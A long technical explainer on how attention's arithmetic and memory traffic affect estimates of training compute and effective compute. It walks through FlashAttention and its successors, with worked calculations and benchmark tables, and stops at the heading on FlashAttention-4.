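# How efficient attention and state-space models affect estimates of effective compute

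## What attention costs and what effective compute means

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for better methods. This puts models from 2020 and 2026 on the same scale. Forecasters use it to distinguish progress due to more chips from progress due to better algorithms and data.

Most language models use attention to relate each piece of text to what came before, and the resources this takes rise steeply with the length of the text. Since 2022 researchers have found ways to run attention faster, to store less data for it, and to replace some of it with other layers. Some of these replacements are state-space models, which compress all earlier text into a summary of fixed size. How much such savings should raise an estimate of effective compute depends on how much attention uses to begin with, and the answer differs for arithmetic,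 chip time, memory and money.

### How attention works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, widening it to 4d numbers and narrowing it back to d.

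For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first token draws on the second, and the value is the information that it draws. Written for all tokens at once, with one row per token in each of Q, K and V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

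where d_k is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds the score of every query against every key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1.

In the three-token sequence "the cat sat", if d_k is 4 and the query of "sat" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "the", "cat" and "sat", dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three value vectors begin with 10, 20 and 30, the output for "sat" begins with about 21.5, most of it from "cat".

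Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Their transformer also ran eight attention "heads" in parallel in each layer, each using vectors of length 64 rather than 512. Each head can pick out a different relation between tokens, and the total computation stays close to that of one head at full width.

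A model that generates text must predict each token from earlier ones only, so a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero. In "the cat sat", the mask leaves six of the nine weights. For a context of n tokens it leaves n(n+1)/2, about half of n², so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations, where d is the size of the vector representing each token, while a recurrent layer, which reads tokens one after another, takes on the order of n·d². Attention therefore needed fewer operations when n was less than d, which was usually the case in machine translation at the time, where each text was a single sentence.

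### Training compute and the term it leaves out

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. At short context lengths, nearly all of a transformer's FLOPs come from multiplying token vectors by matrices of learned parameters. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter.

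Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass performs two of the same size: one gives the gradient for the parameters, the other the gradient for the inputs, which the layers below need. That adds 4 FLOPs per parameter. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

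C ≈ 6ND

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which left the embedding parameters out of N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, N counts only the parameters that each token uses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, which has 501.3 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model's pretraining compute comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

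The formula misses one piece of work. Multiplying queries by keys, and attention weights by values, involves no parameters, so neither shows up in N. A token that attends to t tokens needs 2td FLOPs for its scores and another 2td for the weighted average of values, with all heads counted together. Under a causal mask t averages about n/2, which makes 2nd FLOPs per token in each layer. The parameters of that layer number 12d²: four matrices of d × d for the queries, keys, values and output, and two of d × 4d in the feed-forward network. They cost 24d² FLOPs per token. Therefore

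attention FLOPs ÷ all other FLOPs ≈ 2nd ÷ 24d² = n/(12d)

The backward pass costs twice the forward pass for both parts, so the ratio holds for training as a whole.

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because they trained mostly on contexts of 1,024 tokens, with models much wider than n/12. Dropping it is still reasonable for a model of width 8,192 at 2,048 tokens, where attention adds about 2%. At 131,072 tokens, attention adds 133%, so the true count is 2.33 times 6ND. According to the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), if a developer enlarges a model and keeps its proportions, the relative weight of the attention term is inversely proportional to the cube root of N. At the same context length, attention therefore adds half as large a percentage in a model with eight times the parameters.

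All this assumes a dense transformer with full attention in every layer, a feed-forward width of 4d, a kernel (the program that runs an operation on a GPU) that skips the masked half of the scores, and one long document per sequence. It also treats softmax, normalisation and embeddings as negligible. The one-document assumption often fails because developers pack many short documents into one training sequence. Reflection AI did this for Beam and limited attention to tokens in the same document. The attention FLOPs it left out of its count were about 2% of the pretraining total.

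Published formulas also differ in what they count. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a common convention that includes all n² scores, masked or not, and so doubles the ratio to n/(6d). An online textbook chapter by Google DeepMind engineers, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, includes all the scores too, but assumes a feed-forward network with three matrices instead of two and arrives at n/(8d). For a width of 8,192 the choice looks like this:

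| Convention | Ratio | At 2,048 tokens | At 131,072 tokens | Attention equals the rest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scores, two feed-forward matrices | n/(12d) | 2.1% | 133% | 98,304 tokens |
| All scores, three feed-forward matrices | n/(8d) | 3.1% | 200% | 65,536 tokens |
| All scores, two feed-forward matrices | n/(6d) | 4.2% | 267% | 49,152 tokens |

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports 57.9 billion FLOPs per token for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens. This includes 12.9 billion for attention, counting all scores. A causal count would reduce the attention figure to 6.4 billion and the total by about 11%.

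### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A trained model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as the forward pass does in training. During decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before.

Every new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Those never change once the model has computed them, so serving software stores them in a KV cache and reads them back at each step. For one sequence the cache takes up

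2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. How To Scale Your Model works through a model with 64 layers and KV heads whose dimensions add up to 8,192. At one byte per number, a context of 8,192 tokens fills 8 GiB, or 1 MiB per token. By the same formula 131,072 tokens fill 128 GiB, more than an Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB can hold, and that is for a single user and before the model's own parameters. Many models therefore have fewer KV heads than query heads.

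### When memory traffic sets the speed

A GPU's main memory, HBM, is large and comparatively slow, and holds the parameters and the KV cache. Its SRAM sits on the chip next to the arithmetic units and is small but much faster. A kernel moves data from HBM into SRAM, computes, and writes the results back. If the transfers overlap with the arithmetic, the kernel takes about as long as the slower of the two.

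Whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a calculation's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it moves. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists the H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic and its HBM at 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so a calculation needs nearly 300 FLOPs per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. Below that, attainable speed is the intensity times the memory bandwidth, regardless of the chip's peak FLOPs per second. In an extreme case from ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), slides from a supercomputing course, adding one list of numbers to a multiple of another takes 2 FLOPs for every 24 bytes, an intensity of 0.083.

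Multiplying a batch of token vectors by a large matrix has an arithmetic intensity roughly equal to the number of tokens in the batch, because each parameter is loaded once and used for every token. Training and prefill process thousands of tokens together, so they are well above the threshold. Decode for a single user processes one token at a time, so each two-byte parameter is used for only 2 FLOPs and the H100 runs below 1% of its peak. Serving about 300 users at once solves this problem for the parameters but not for the KV cache, because each user has a separate one.

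In the 8 GiB example, an H100 takes about 2.6 milliseconds to read the cache for one new token, while the attention arithmetic would take less than 0.02 milliseconds at peak speed. More bandwidth or a smaller cache would speed up this step, but cutting its FLOPs would barely change the time. During prefill, many queries use each loaded key and value, and arithmetic intensity grows with prompt length as long as the n × n table of scores is not stored in HBM. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, meets this condition.

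The usual measure of how well a training run or a server uses its chips is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token ÷ peak FLOPs per second

and points out that in memory-bound work MFU drops while the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display can stay high. A chip waiting for data still looks busy.

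Beam's pretraining took much longer than its FLOP count alone would suggest. Reflection AI used 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. At that peak, the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would have taken 2.8 days, but the run took 21.9 days. At the average model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 18%, it would have taken about 15.5 days. Crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster explain most of the remaining time.

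MFU figures need the same care as FLOP counts. In Beam's later training on long texts, median MFU was 13.7% at a context of 32K tokens and 7.7% at 512K. Reflection AI's numerator is 6 FLOPs per active parameter and excludes attention, which hardly matters in pretraining but could matter a good deal at 512K. Some of the apparent drop may therefore come from leaving out useful work, and Reflection AI warns against treating the differences in MFU as differences in efficiency until FLOPs are counted consistently.

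### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an established training method needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to reach a certain loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token, and a new method needs only 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new one, which here is 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the same measure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, where one algorithm is twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

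Effective compute is then physical training compute multiplied by the gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs with the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ old-method FLOPs. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, presents this as a graph in which capability rises with training compute and a better method shifts the curve to the left. If the old and new curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. The post warns that they may not be, in which case a CEG measured on small models can be far off for large ones. A CEG is therefore incomplete without the reference method, the performance measure and the amount of compute at which it was measured.

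CEG also depends on how one counts compute. Ho and colleagues take physical compute as 6ND and build effective compute from "effective" parameters and "effective" data. If a method removed every attention FLOP from a model of width 8,192 trained at 131,072 tokens, without changing N, D or the loss, its CEG would be 2.33 on a full count but exactly 1 with compute taken as 6ND, because 6ND doesn't include the FLOPs that the method removes.

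### FLOPs, chip time, memory and money

People call a method "efficient" when it saves any of four things, but saving one does not necessarily save the others.

FLOPs count only arithmetic. A kernel that performs the same operations with less traffic to HBM therefore has a CEG of 1 when compute is measured in FLOPs, even if it runs several times faster.

Chip time depends on both FLOPs and MFU. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes compute as achieved throughput multiplied by time, so a developer can shorten a run by raising throughput without changing the compute. MFU can vary greatly in decode. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that the same audio language model on one H100 went from 52.7 to 5,694.5 tokens per second, and from 0.096% to 9.95% MFU, when the software processed many requests together instead of one after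 another. *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a 20% improvement on benchmarks is worthless if it comes with a 20% loss of hardware efficiency, and that promising architectures routinely fail for this reason.

Memory limits how long a context can fit on a chip and how many users can share the chip. Storing the KV cache at one byte per number, rather than two, halves its size without changing the number of FLOPs. It also saves time in decode, because the chip has half as much cache to read.

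The dollar cost of a model depends on chip prices and on how a developer divides work between training and serving. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares two models that reach the same loss, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens and one with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train, but once each has processed 200 billion tokens for users, the smaller one has used 2.6% fewer FLOPs in total. The paper calculates the cheapest model in dollars separately. It can differ from the model that uses the fewest FLOPs, because a FLOP in decode, at low MFU, takes up far more chip time than a FLOP in training.

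## 2022: FlashAttention reduces memory traffic

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers trying to make attention more efficient mostly looked for ways to compute far fewer of the n² scores that standard attention computes for a sequence of n tokens. These methods often ran no faster than standard attention, at least at the sequence lengths then used to train language models. FlashAttention, a GPU kernel from 2022, performs slightly more arithmetic than standard attention and gives the same output, but it runs several times faster because it moves much less data to and from GPU memory.

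### Approximate attention, 2019 to 2021

Softmax gives most of the weight to the largest scores, so a query mainly needs the keys most similar to it. *Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) looks for those keys with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors probably share one. Reformer multiplies a vector x by a random matrix R, concatenates xR with −xR, and uses the position of the largest entry as the bucket number. It then sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the sorted list into equal chunks, and lets each token attend to its own chunk and the one before. The amount of computation grows with n log n instead of n².

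Similar vectors sometimes land in different buckets by chance, so Reformer can repeat the hashing with new random matrices, though each round adds compute. On a task that required copying 511 symbols, a one-layer model trained with four rounds of hashing was 99.9% accurate when tested with four rounds and 91.9% accurate with one.

*Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead shortens the list of keys and values. One learned matrix mixes the n keys into k new ones, and another does the same for the values, so the table of scores shrinks from n × n to n × k. With k at 256 and a context of 4,096 tokens, the table is 16 times smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that k need not grow with n for a given error, though the review *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the assumptions behind Linformer's theory very restrictive. The method also has a practical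 problem in models that generate text, because each new key mixes all the tokens, including later ones, and a causal mask can't remove the later tokens from the mixture.

Performer, introduced in *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2020), changes the order of multiplication. If the weight of a query q on a key k were a dot product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a vector into r numbers, one could multiply the keys by the values first. This gives a small matrix φ(K)ᵀV with r rows, which is then applied to each query. There is no need to compute the n × n table of weights, so computation grows in proportion to n. The exponential in softmax doesn't split up exactly this way, so Performer uses a random φ that gives the right weights on average. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, the approximation is worse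 when attention is sharp, meaning that a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

### Why fewer FLOPs did not mean less time

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) timed Linformer, Performer and Reformer against a standard transformer on Google's TPU v3 chips. At about 1,000 tokens, Linformer and Performer ran 1.2 times as fast as the standard model, and Reformer ran half as fast. At about 4,000 tokens, Linformer ran 5.5 times as fast, Performer 5.7 times and Reformer 0.8 times. All three were less accurate than the standard transformer, which averaged 54.4 over five tasks, compared with 51.4 for Linformer and Performer and 50.7 for Reformer. Tay and colleagues fixed hyperparameters such as the number of layers and heads for all models, and warn that tuning could change the order.

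Language models of the time, however, worked on short inputs. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a context of 1,024 tokens, and Google's BERT had one of 512. For the medium-sized GPT-2, which has a width of 1,024, the ratio n/(12 × width) is about 8%, so eliminating all of attention's arithmetic would reduce the total by less than 8%.

Approximating attention also adds work. Reformer must hash, sort and regroup tokens before computing any scores, and Singh considers this overhead high enough to offset the better growth rate. These extra steps partly replace dense matrix multiplication, the operation for which chips and software are best optimised.

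Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued in *FlashAttention* that designers of approximate attention methods had concentrated on reducing FLOPs and tended to ignore the time it takes to move data. Softmax, masking and dropout (which sets random attention weights to zero during training) do little arithmetic per byte of data moved, so a method that removes FLOPs but still sends its intermediate results through HBM may be little faster.

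### What standard attention writes to HBM

Let d now be the dimension of one attention head, usually 64 or 128, rather than the width of the whole model. Q, K, V and the output O then have n × d entries each. The standard implementation works in three steps:

1. Load Q and K from HBM, compute the scores S = QKᵀ, and write S to HBM.
2. Read S, apply softmax to each row, and write the weights P to HBM.
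3. Read P and V, compute O = PV, and write O to HBM.

S and P have n² entries each. With 1,024 tokens and a head dimension of 64, each is 16 times as large as Q. For one layer of GPT-2 medium, with 16 heads and a batch of 64 sequences, S takes about 2.1 GB at two bytes per number. The steps above write and read both S and P once, which moves 8.6 GB in total. Even an H100, which is newer than the chips Dao and colleagues used, needs about 2.6 milliseconds to move that much data, while the two matrix multiplications take 0.3 milliseconds at peak speed. Masking or dropout in separate kernels adds more reads and writes.

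Programmers usually speed up such a sequence with kernel fusion, which combines several steps in one kernel that reads the data from HBM and writes it back only once. Attention is hard to fuse for two reasons. First, softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, so no weight is final until the kernel has processed every key, and a large table of scores doesn't fit in SRAM. Second, the backward pass in training needs S and P again, so a fused kernel would normally still write one of them to HBM.

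### Softmax one block at a time

Before exponentiating the scores, software subtracts the largest score in the row, m, from each one, because the exponential of a large score exceeds what a 16-bit number can represent. The subtraction divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the weights don't change. An ordinary implementation therefore goes through the row three times, first to find m, then to sum the exponentials, and finally to divide by that sum. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax* (2024) counts four memory accesses per score, three reads and one write.

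*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) merged the first two passes. Its method keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ, and rescales the sum whenever a larger score replaces the maximum. This cut memory accesses from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on Nvidia's V100 GPU.

The same rescaling works for whole blocks of scores. Take the scores 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that the first block contains 1 and 2 and the second contains 3:

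- After the first block, m = 2 and ℓ = e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.368 + 1 = 1.368.
- After the second block, m = 3 and ℓ = 1.368 × e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.503 + 1 = 1.503.

The direct calculation with all three scores gives e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503, the same sum.

The kernel can also compute the output block by block. If the three tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30, the first block gives (0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 1.368 = 17.31. For the second block, the kernel multiplies this output by the rescaled old sum, 0.503, adds the new value, and divides by the new sum, which gives (0.503 × 17.31 + 1 × 30) ÷ 1.503 = 25.75. Softmax over all three scores at once gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which also produce an output of 25.75. The result is exact apart from ordinary rounding error. The kernel can discard the first block's scores as soon as it has updated m, ℓ and the output.

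### Tiling and recomputation

FlashAttention uses this to compute all of attention in a single kernel. Dao and colleagues developed it on Nvidia's A100, which has 40 or 80 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors has 192 KB of SRAM. The researchers estimate the bandwidth of this SRAM at about 19 terabytes per second.

The kernel splits Q, K and V into blocks that fit into SRAM, which is called tiling. It loads the first block of keys and values, then goes through all the blocks of queries. For each query block, it loads the queries with their current output, m and ℓ, computes the scores on the chip, updates the output, m and ℓ as in the example above, and writes them back to HBM. It then repeats this for each remaining block of keys and values. After the last one, every row of O is complete, and the kernel has never stored the n × n tables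 in HBM.

About 100 KB of SRAM can hold some 50,000 two-byte numbers. Dao and colleagues set the block length to a quarter of that number divided by the head dimension, d. When d is 64, each block holds nearly 200 keys, so a context of 1,024 tokens needs six blocks.

For the backward pass, FlashAttention stores the output and each row's m and ℓ, then recomputes the scores from blocks of Q and K loaded into SRAM. It obtains each weight as e^(score − m)/ℓ. The softmax gradient also requires a weighted sum over all n entries in a row, which FlashAttention computes as the dot product of the output row and its gradient, each only d numbers long. The kernel saves the state of the random number generator so that it can regenerate the dropout pattern instead of storing it.

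Programmers had long used recomputation to save memory, which normally slowed the backward pass. In FlashAttention, recomputation makes the backward pass faster, because computing a block of scores again takes less time than reading it from HBM.

Most of the techniques in FlashAttention were already known. Kitaev and colleagues noted in 2020 that software can compute attention without storing the whole score table, which for 64,000 tokens would take 16 GB in 32-bit numbers. They computed attention for one query at a time and recomputed it in the backward pass, which they expected to be less efficient than the standard method. In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, Rabe and Staats (2021) reduced the memory overhead at 16,384 tokens by a factor of 59 for inference and 32 for training, with a runtime within a few percent of the standard method's.

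Like FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats's method works in blocks and recomputes the table, but it brought no speedup. Dao and colleagues attribute this to what each method is designed to minimise. Rabe and Staats tried to minimise peak memory use, which can be very low even when a method moves an enormous amount of data back and forth. Their method keeps a temporary output for every block until it combines them at the end. FlashAttention is designed to minimise the number of reads and writes, and it maintains one running output.

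### How much traffic the method saves

Dao and colleagues prove that standard attention needs Θ(nd + n²) accesses to HBM and FlashAttention needs Θ(n²d²/M), where M is how many numbers fit in SRAM. Θ means that the accesses grow in proportion to the expression, up to a constant factor. The second formula follows from the loop. SRAM has room for a block of on the order of M/d keys, so there are about nd/M blocks. For each block, the kernel goes through all the queries and outputs, about nd numbers, which gives a total of about n²d²/M. The same formulas hold for the backward pass.

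On long inputs, FlashAttention reduces memory traffic by a factor of roughly M/d², where M is how many numbers fit in SRAM and d is the head dimension. With M at 50,000, that factor is 12 for a head dimension of 64 but only 3 for a head dimension of 128. Constant factors shift these values, but the trend matches the measurements by Dao and colleagues, who found smaller speedups at 128.

The theorem holds for d ≤ M ≤ nd, meaning that SRAM must have room for at least one vector but be no larger than the whole matrix of keys. The upper condition can fail on short inputs. At 512 tokens and a head dimension of 64, the keys come to 32,768 numbers, which is less than an M of 50,000. The formula would then give less traffic than it takes to read the inputs and write the output, which is impossible.

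No exact attention algorithm can asymptotically beat FlashAttention's n²d²/M memory accesses at every SRAM size M in that range. The proof uses only the upper end of the range, where M is about nd. There the formula gives about nd accesses, and any algorithm needs that many to read Q, K and V. The proof does not settle whether some algorithm does better at a particular smaller M, and Dao and colleagues leave that question to future work. Singh reads the result in the same limited way and adds that FlashAttention's traffic is still quadratic in n.

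FlashAttention lowers the growth rate of memory use. Apart from inputs and outputs, it has to store only m and ℓ for each token, so its memory grows in proportion to n. The arithmetic remains proportional to n²d.

### More FLOPs, less time

Dao and colleagues tested their explanation on the attention of GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens, 16 heads of dimension 64 and a batch of 64 sequences. On an A100 they measured the forward and backward passes together:

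| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| HBM reads and writes (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 times less |
| Runtime (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times faster |

The absolute FLOP counts look several times too low for a batch of 64, so the ratio is more reliable. It roughly matches the expected increase of 17%, since standard attention takes six large matrix multiplications, two forward and four backward, and recomputing the scores adds a seventh.

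Runtime fell by less than HBM traffic did, which suggests that something else had begun to limit speed. A second experiment, in which Dao and colleagues enlarged the blocks, also suggests this. Larger blocks reduce traffic because the algorithm makes fewer passes over the queries. Runtime fell too, but only up to a block size of 256. Beyond that, they write, other factors such as arithmetic limited runtime.

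They also compared FlashAttention with the approximate methods at many lengths, using 8 heads of dimension 64 and a batch of 16, without masking or dropout. The times are in milliseconds for both passes:

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens | Memory at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PyTorch) | 1.2 | 3.7 | 50.4 | out of memory | 17,024 MB |
| Reformer | 13.2 | 25.9 | 105.0 | out of memory | 12,067 MB |
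| Linformer | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 100.5 | 1,652 MB |
| FlashAttention | 0.7 | 2.3 | 30.1 | 7,492.9 | 836 MB |

At 512 tokens, FlashAttention is the fastest of the four. Linformer overtakes it by 1,024 tokens and is about 75 times as fast at 65,536, which supports using approximate methods for very long inputs. FlashAttention's growth rates match the theory, which predicts linear memory and quadratic runtime. When the input grows 16-fold, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, its memory also grows 16-fold, from 836 to 13,376 MB, and its runtime grows 249-fold, close to 16² = 256.

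### End-to-end training speedups

Attention is only part of a training step, so the gain for a whole run is smaller than for attention alone. It also depends a great deal on the baseline. These are the runs that Dao and colleagues report, each on eight A100s:

| Model | Context | Baseline | Baseline time | With FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | Nvidia's record in MLPerf 1.1 | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15× |
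| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0× |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7× |

The GPT-2 models reached practically the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) with all three implementations, as they should if the output of attention is the same. The often-quoted threefold speedup is relative to the widely used Hugging Face library. The speedup over Megatron-LM, Nvidia's optimised training code, was 1.7 times. The paper's introduction gives a threefold speedup over both, which its table doesn't support.

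Even a 1.7-fold speedup is remarkable when attention adds only about 8% to the FLOPs. FlashAttention cut training time from Megatron-LM's 11.5 days to 6.9, a 40% reduction. If the two runs differed only in how they computed attention, attention took at least 40% of the Megatron-LM run's time.

The BERT result is weaker evidence. Dao and colleagues compared their run with a time Nvidia had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed, so the comparison was not controlled. Both times were reported as plus or minus about a minute and a half. According to Dao and colleagues, almost all BERT submissions on Nvidia GPUs already used FMHA, the fused attention kernel from which FlashAttention's code was developed. In a direct test, FlashAttention was only 5% faster than FMHA at 512 tokens and 4% slower at 128. If Nvidia's record run used FMHA too, most of the 15% speedup must have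 come from something else.

On the Long Range Arena tasks, with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention trained 2.4 times as fast as a standard transformer, with an average accuracy of 59.8 against 59.3. Linformer was slightly faster, at 2.5 times, but its accuracy was 54.9. Performer was 1.8 times as fast with an accuracy of 58.9, and Reformer was 1.3 times as fast with 57.6. Tay and colleagues had measured a much larger speedup for Performer, 5.7 times, but they used different hardware and their figure is for the longest inputs, while the new one also averages over shorter tasks. Performer was also unstable in mixed precision, the faster number format that nearly all the other models used.

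Developers can use the time FlashAttention saves to train with longer contexts. GPT-2 small with FlashAttention and a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days and reached a perplexity of 17.5, compared with 4.7 days and 18.2 for Megatron-LM with 1,024 tokens. A faster kernel by itself has a FLOP-based compute-equivalent gain of 1, but it can make a better model practical to train, and that model's lower error does appear in performance measurements. The longer context also takes more FLOPs per token, so only part of the improvement can count as an efficiency gain.

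Some of the benefits appeared only with much longer sequences. In Path-X, one of the Long Range Arena tasks, a model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a line connects two points. Every transformer that Tay and colleagues tried had performed at chance level, but a transformer using FlashAttention got 61.4% right. On classifying long legal cases, raising the context from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved the score from 72.2 to 80.7, though it fell to 79.2 at 16,384 tokens.

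Dao and colleagues also built an approximate version of FlashAttention that skips chosen blocks of the score table. Its memory traffic falls nearly in proportion to the share of blocks it skips. At 65,536 tokens, this version took 50 milliseconds, half of Linformer's time. On Long Range Arena, it was 2.8 times as fast as a standard transformer, and its average accuracy was 59.6. Removing FLOPs can therefore save a lot of time, provided that it also reduces memory traffic.

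FlashAttention's speedup depends on the chip. It was usually 2 to 4 times as fast as standard PyTorch attention on the A100 and 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast on the RTX 3090, which has slower memory than the A100's HBM and so more waiting time to eliminate. The speedup was smaller on the T4, which has less SRAM and therefore requires smaller blocks. Dao and colleagues list as limitations that each new variant of attention needs its own low-level CUDA kernel, which takes considerable engineering effort to write, and that a kernel for one GPU architecture may not work on another.

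## 2023 to 2026: attention kernels follow new hardware

FlashAttention removed most of attention's memory traffic but still left at least half of the A100's arithmetic capacity idle. Its three successors, released between 2023 and 2026, each reached 71% to 75% of peak speed on a different generation of Nvidia chips. The bottleneck moved each time because every new generation speeds up matrix multiplication far more than the rest of the chip.

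### FlashAttention-2 on the A100

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original FlashAttention kernel ran at 30–50% of the A100's peak in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass. Well-optimised matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%.

Part of the gap came from work other than matrix multiplication. The A100 multiplies matrices in special units called tensor cores, at up to 312 trillion FLOPs per second (312 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit numbers. Its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs at 19.5 TFLOP/s, so a FLOP outside the tensor cores takes 16 times as long. FlashAttention-2 reduces this work by dividing the running output by the running sum only once, at the end, instead of after every block as FlashAttention did.

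FlashAttention also left many processors idle, because it gave each attention head of each sequence to one of the A100's 108 processors. A single long sequence with 16 heads left 92 of them unused. FlashAttention-2 also splits the queries into blocks and distributes the blocks across processors. Each processor keeps one block of queries and goes through all the keys and values, so the unfinished output no longer travels to HBM and back. Dao credits this reordering to Phil Tillet, who had implemented it in the GPU language Triton.

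Within a processor, threads work in groups of 32 called warps. The original kernel gave each warp a share of the keys and values, so the warps had to add up their partial results through SRAM. FlashAttention-2 gives each warp its own queries instead, so the warps don't need to combine results in the forward pass.

FlashAttention-2 reached 230 TFLOP/s, about twice the speed of FlashAttention, but whole training runs gained less. For a GPT-style model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s, switching to the new kernel raised throughput by 8% at a context of 2,048 tokens and by 29% at 8,192. Dao reports 225 TFLOP/s per GPU at the longer context, or 72% MFU, but his formula includes the masked half of the attention scores. Leaving out that half gives about 60%, assuming the model has the same width as GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version (2,560).

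### FlashAttention-3 on Hopper

The H100, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Hopper, has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 3.2 times the A100's. FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 unmodified but reached only 335 TFLOP/s. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) puts FlashAttention-2's utilisation at 35%. FlashAttention-2 didn't use Hopper's new instructions and made little use of the chip's ability to run several operations at once.

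Softmax requires exponentials, and the H100 can compute about 3.9 trillion of them per second. With a head dimension of 128, each attention score requires 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication and one exponential, and the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. If the tensor cores waited for every softmax to finish, they would be busy at most two-thirds of the time.

On Hopper, a thread can start a matrix multiplication or a data transfer and do other work while it runs. FlashAttention-3 therefore uses some warps only to load data. Two other groups of warps take turns, with one computing softmax while the other uses the tensor cores. In one test, this alternation raised speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. Each group also starts multiplying the next block of queries and keys before finishing the current block's softmax. In an ablation with 8,448 tokens, the full kernel reached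 661 TFLOP/s, compared with 582 without the overlap inside each group and 570 without separate loading warps.

FlashAttention-3 ran at up to 740 TFLOP/s. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass.

### FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell

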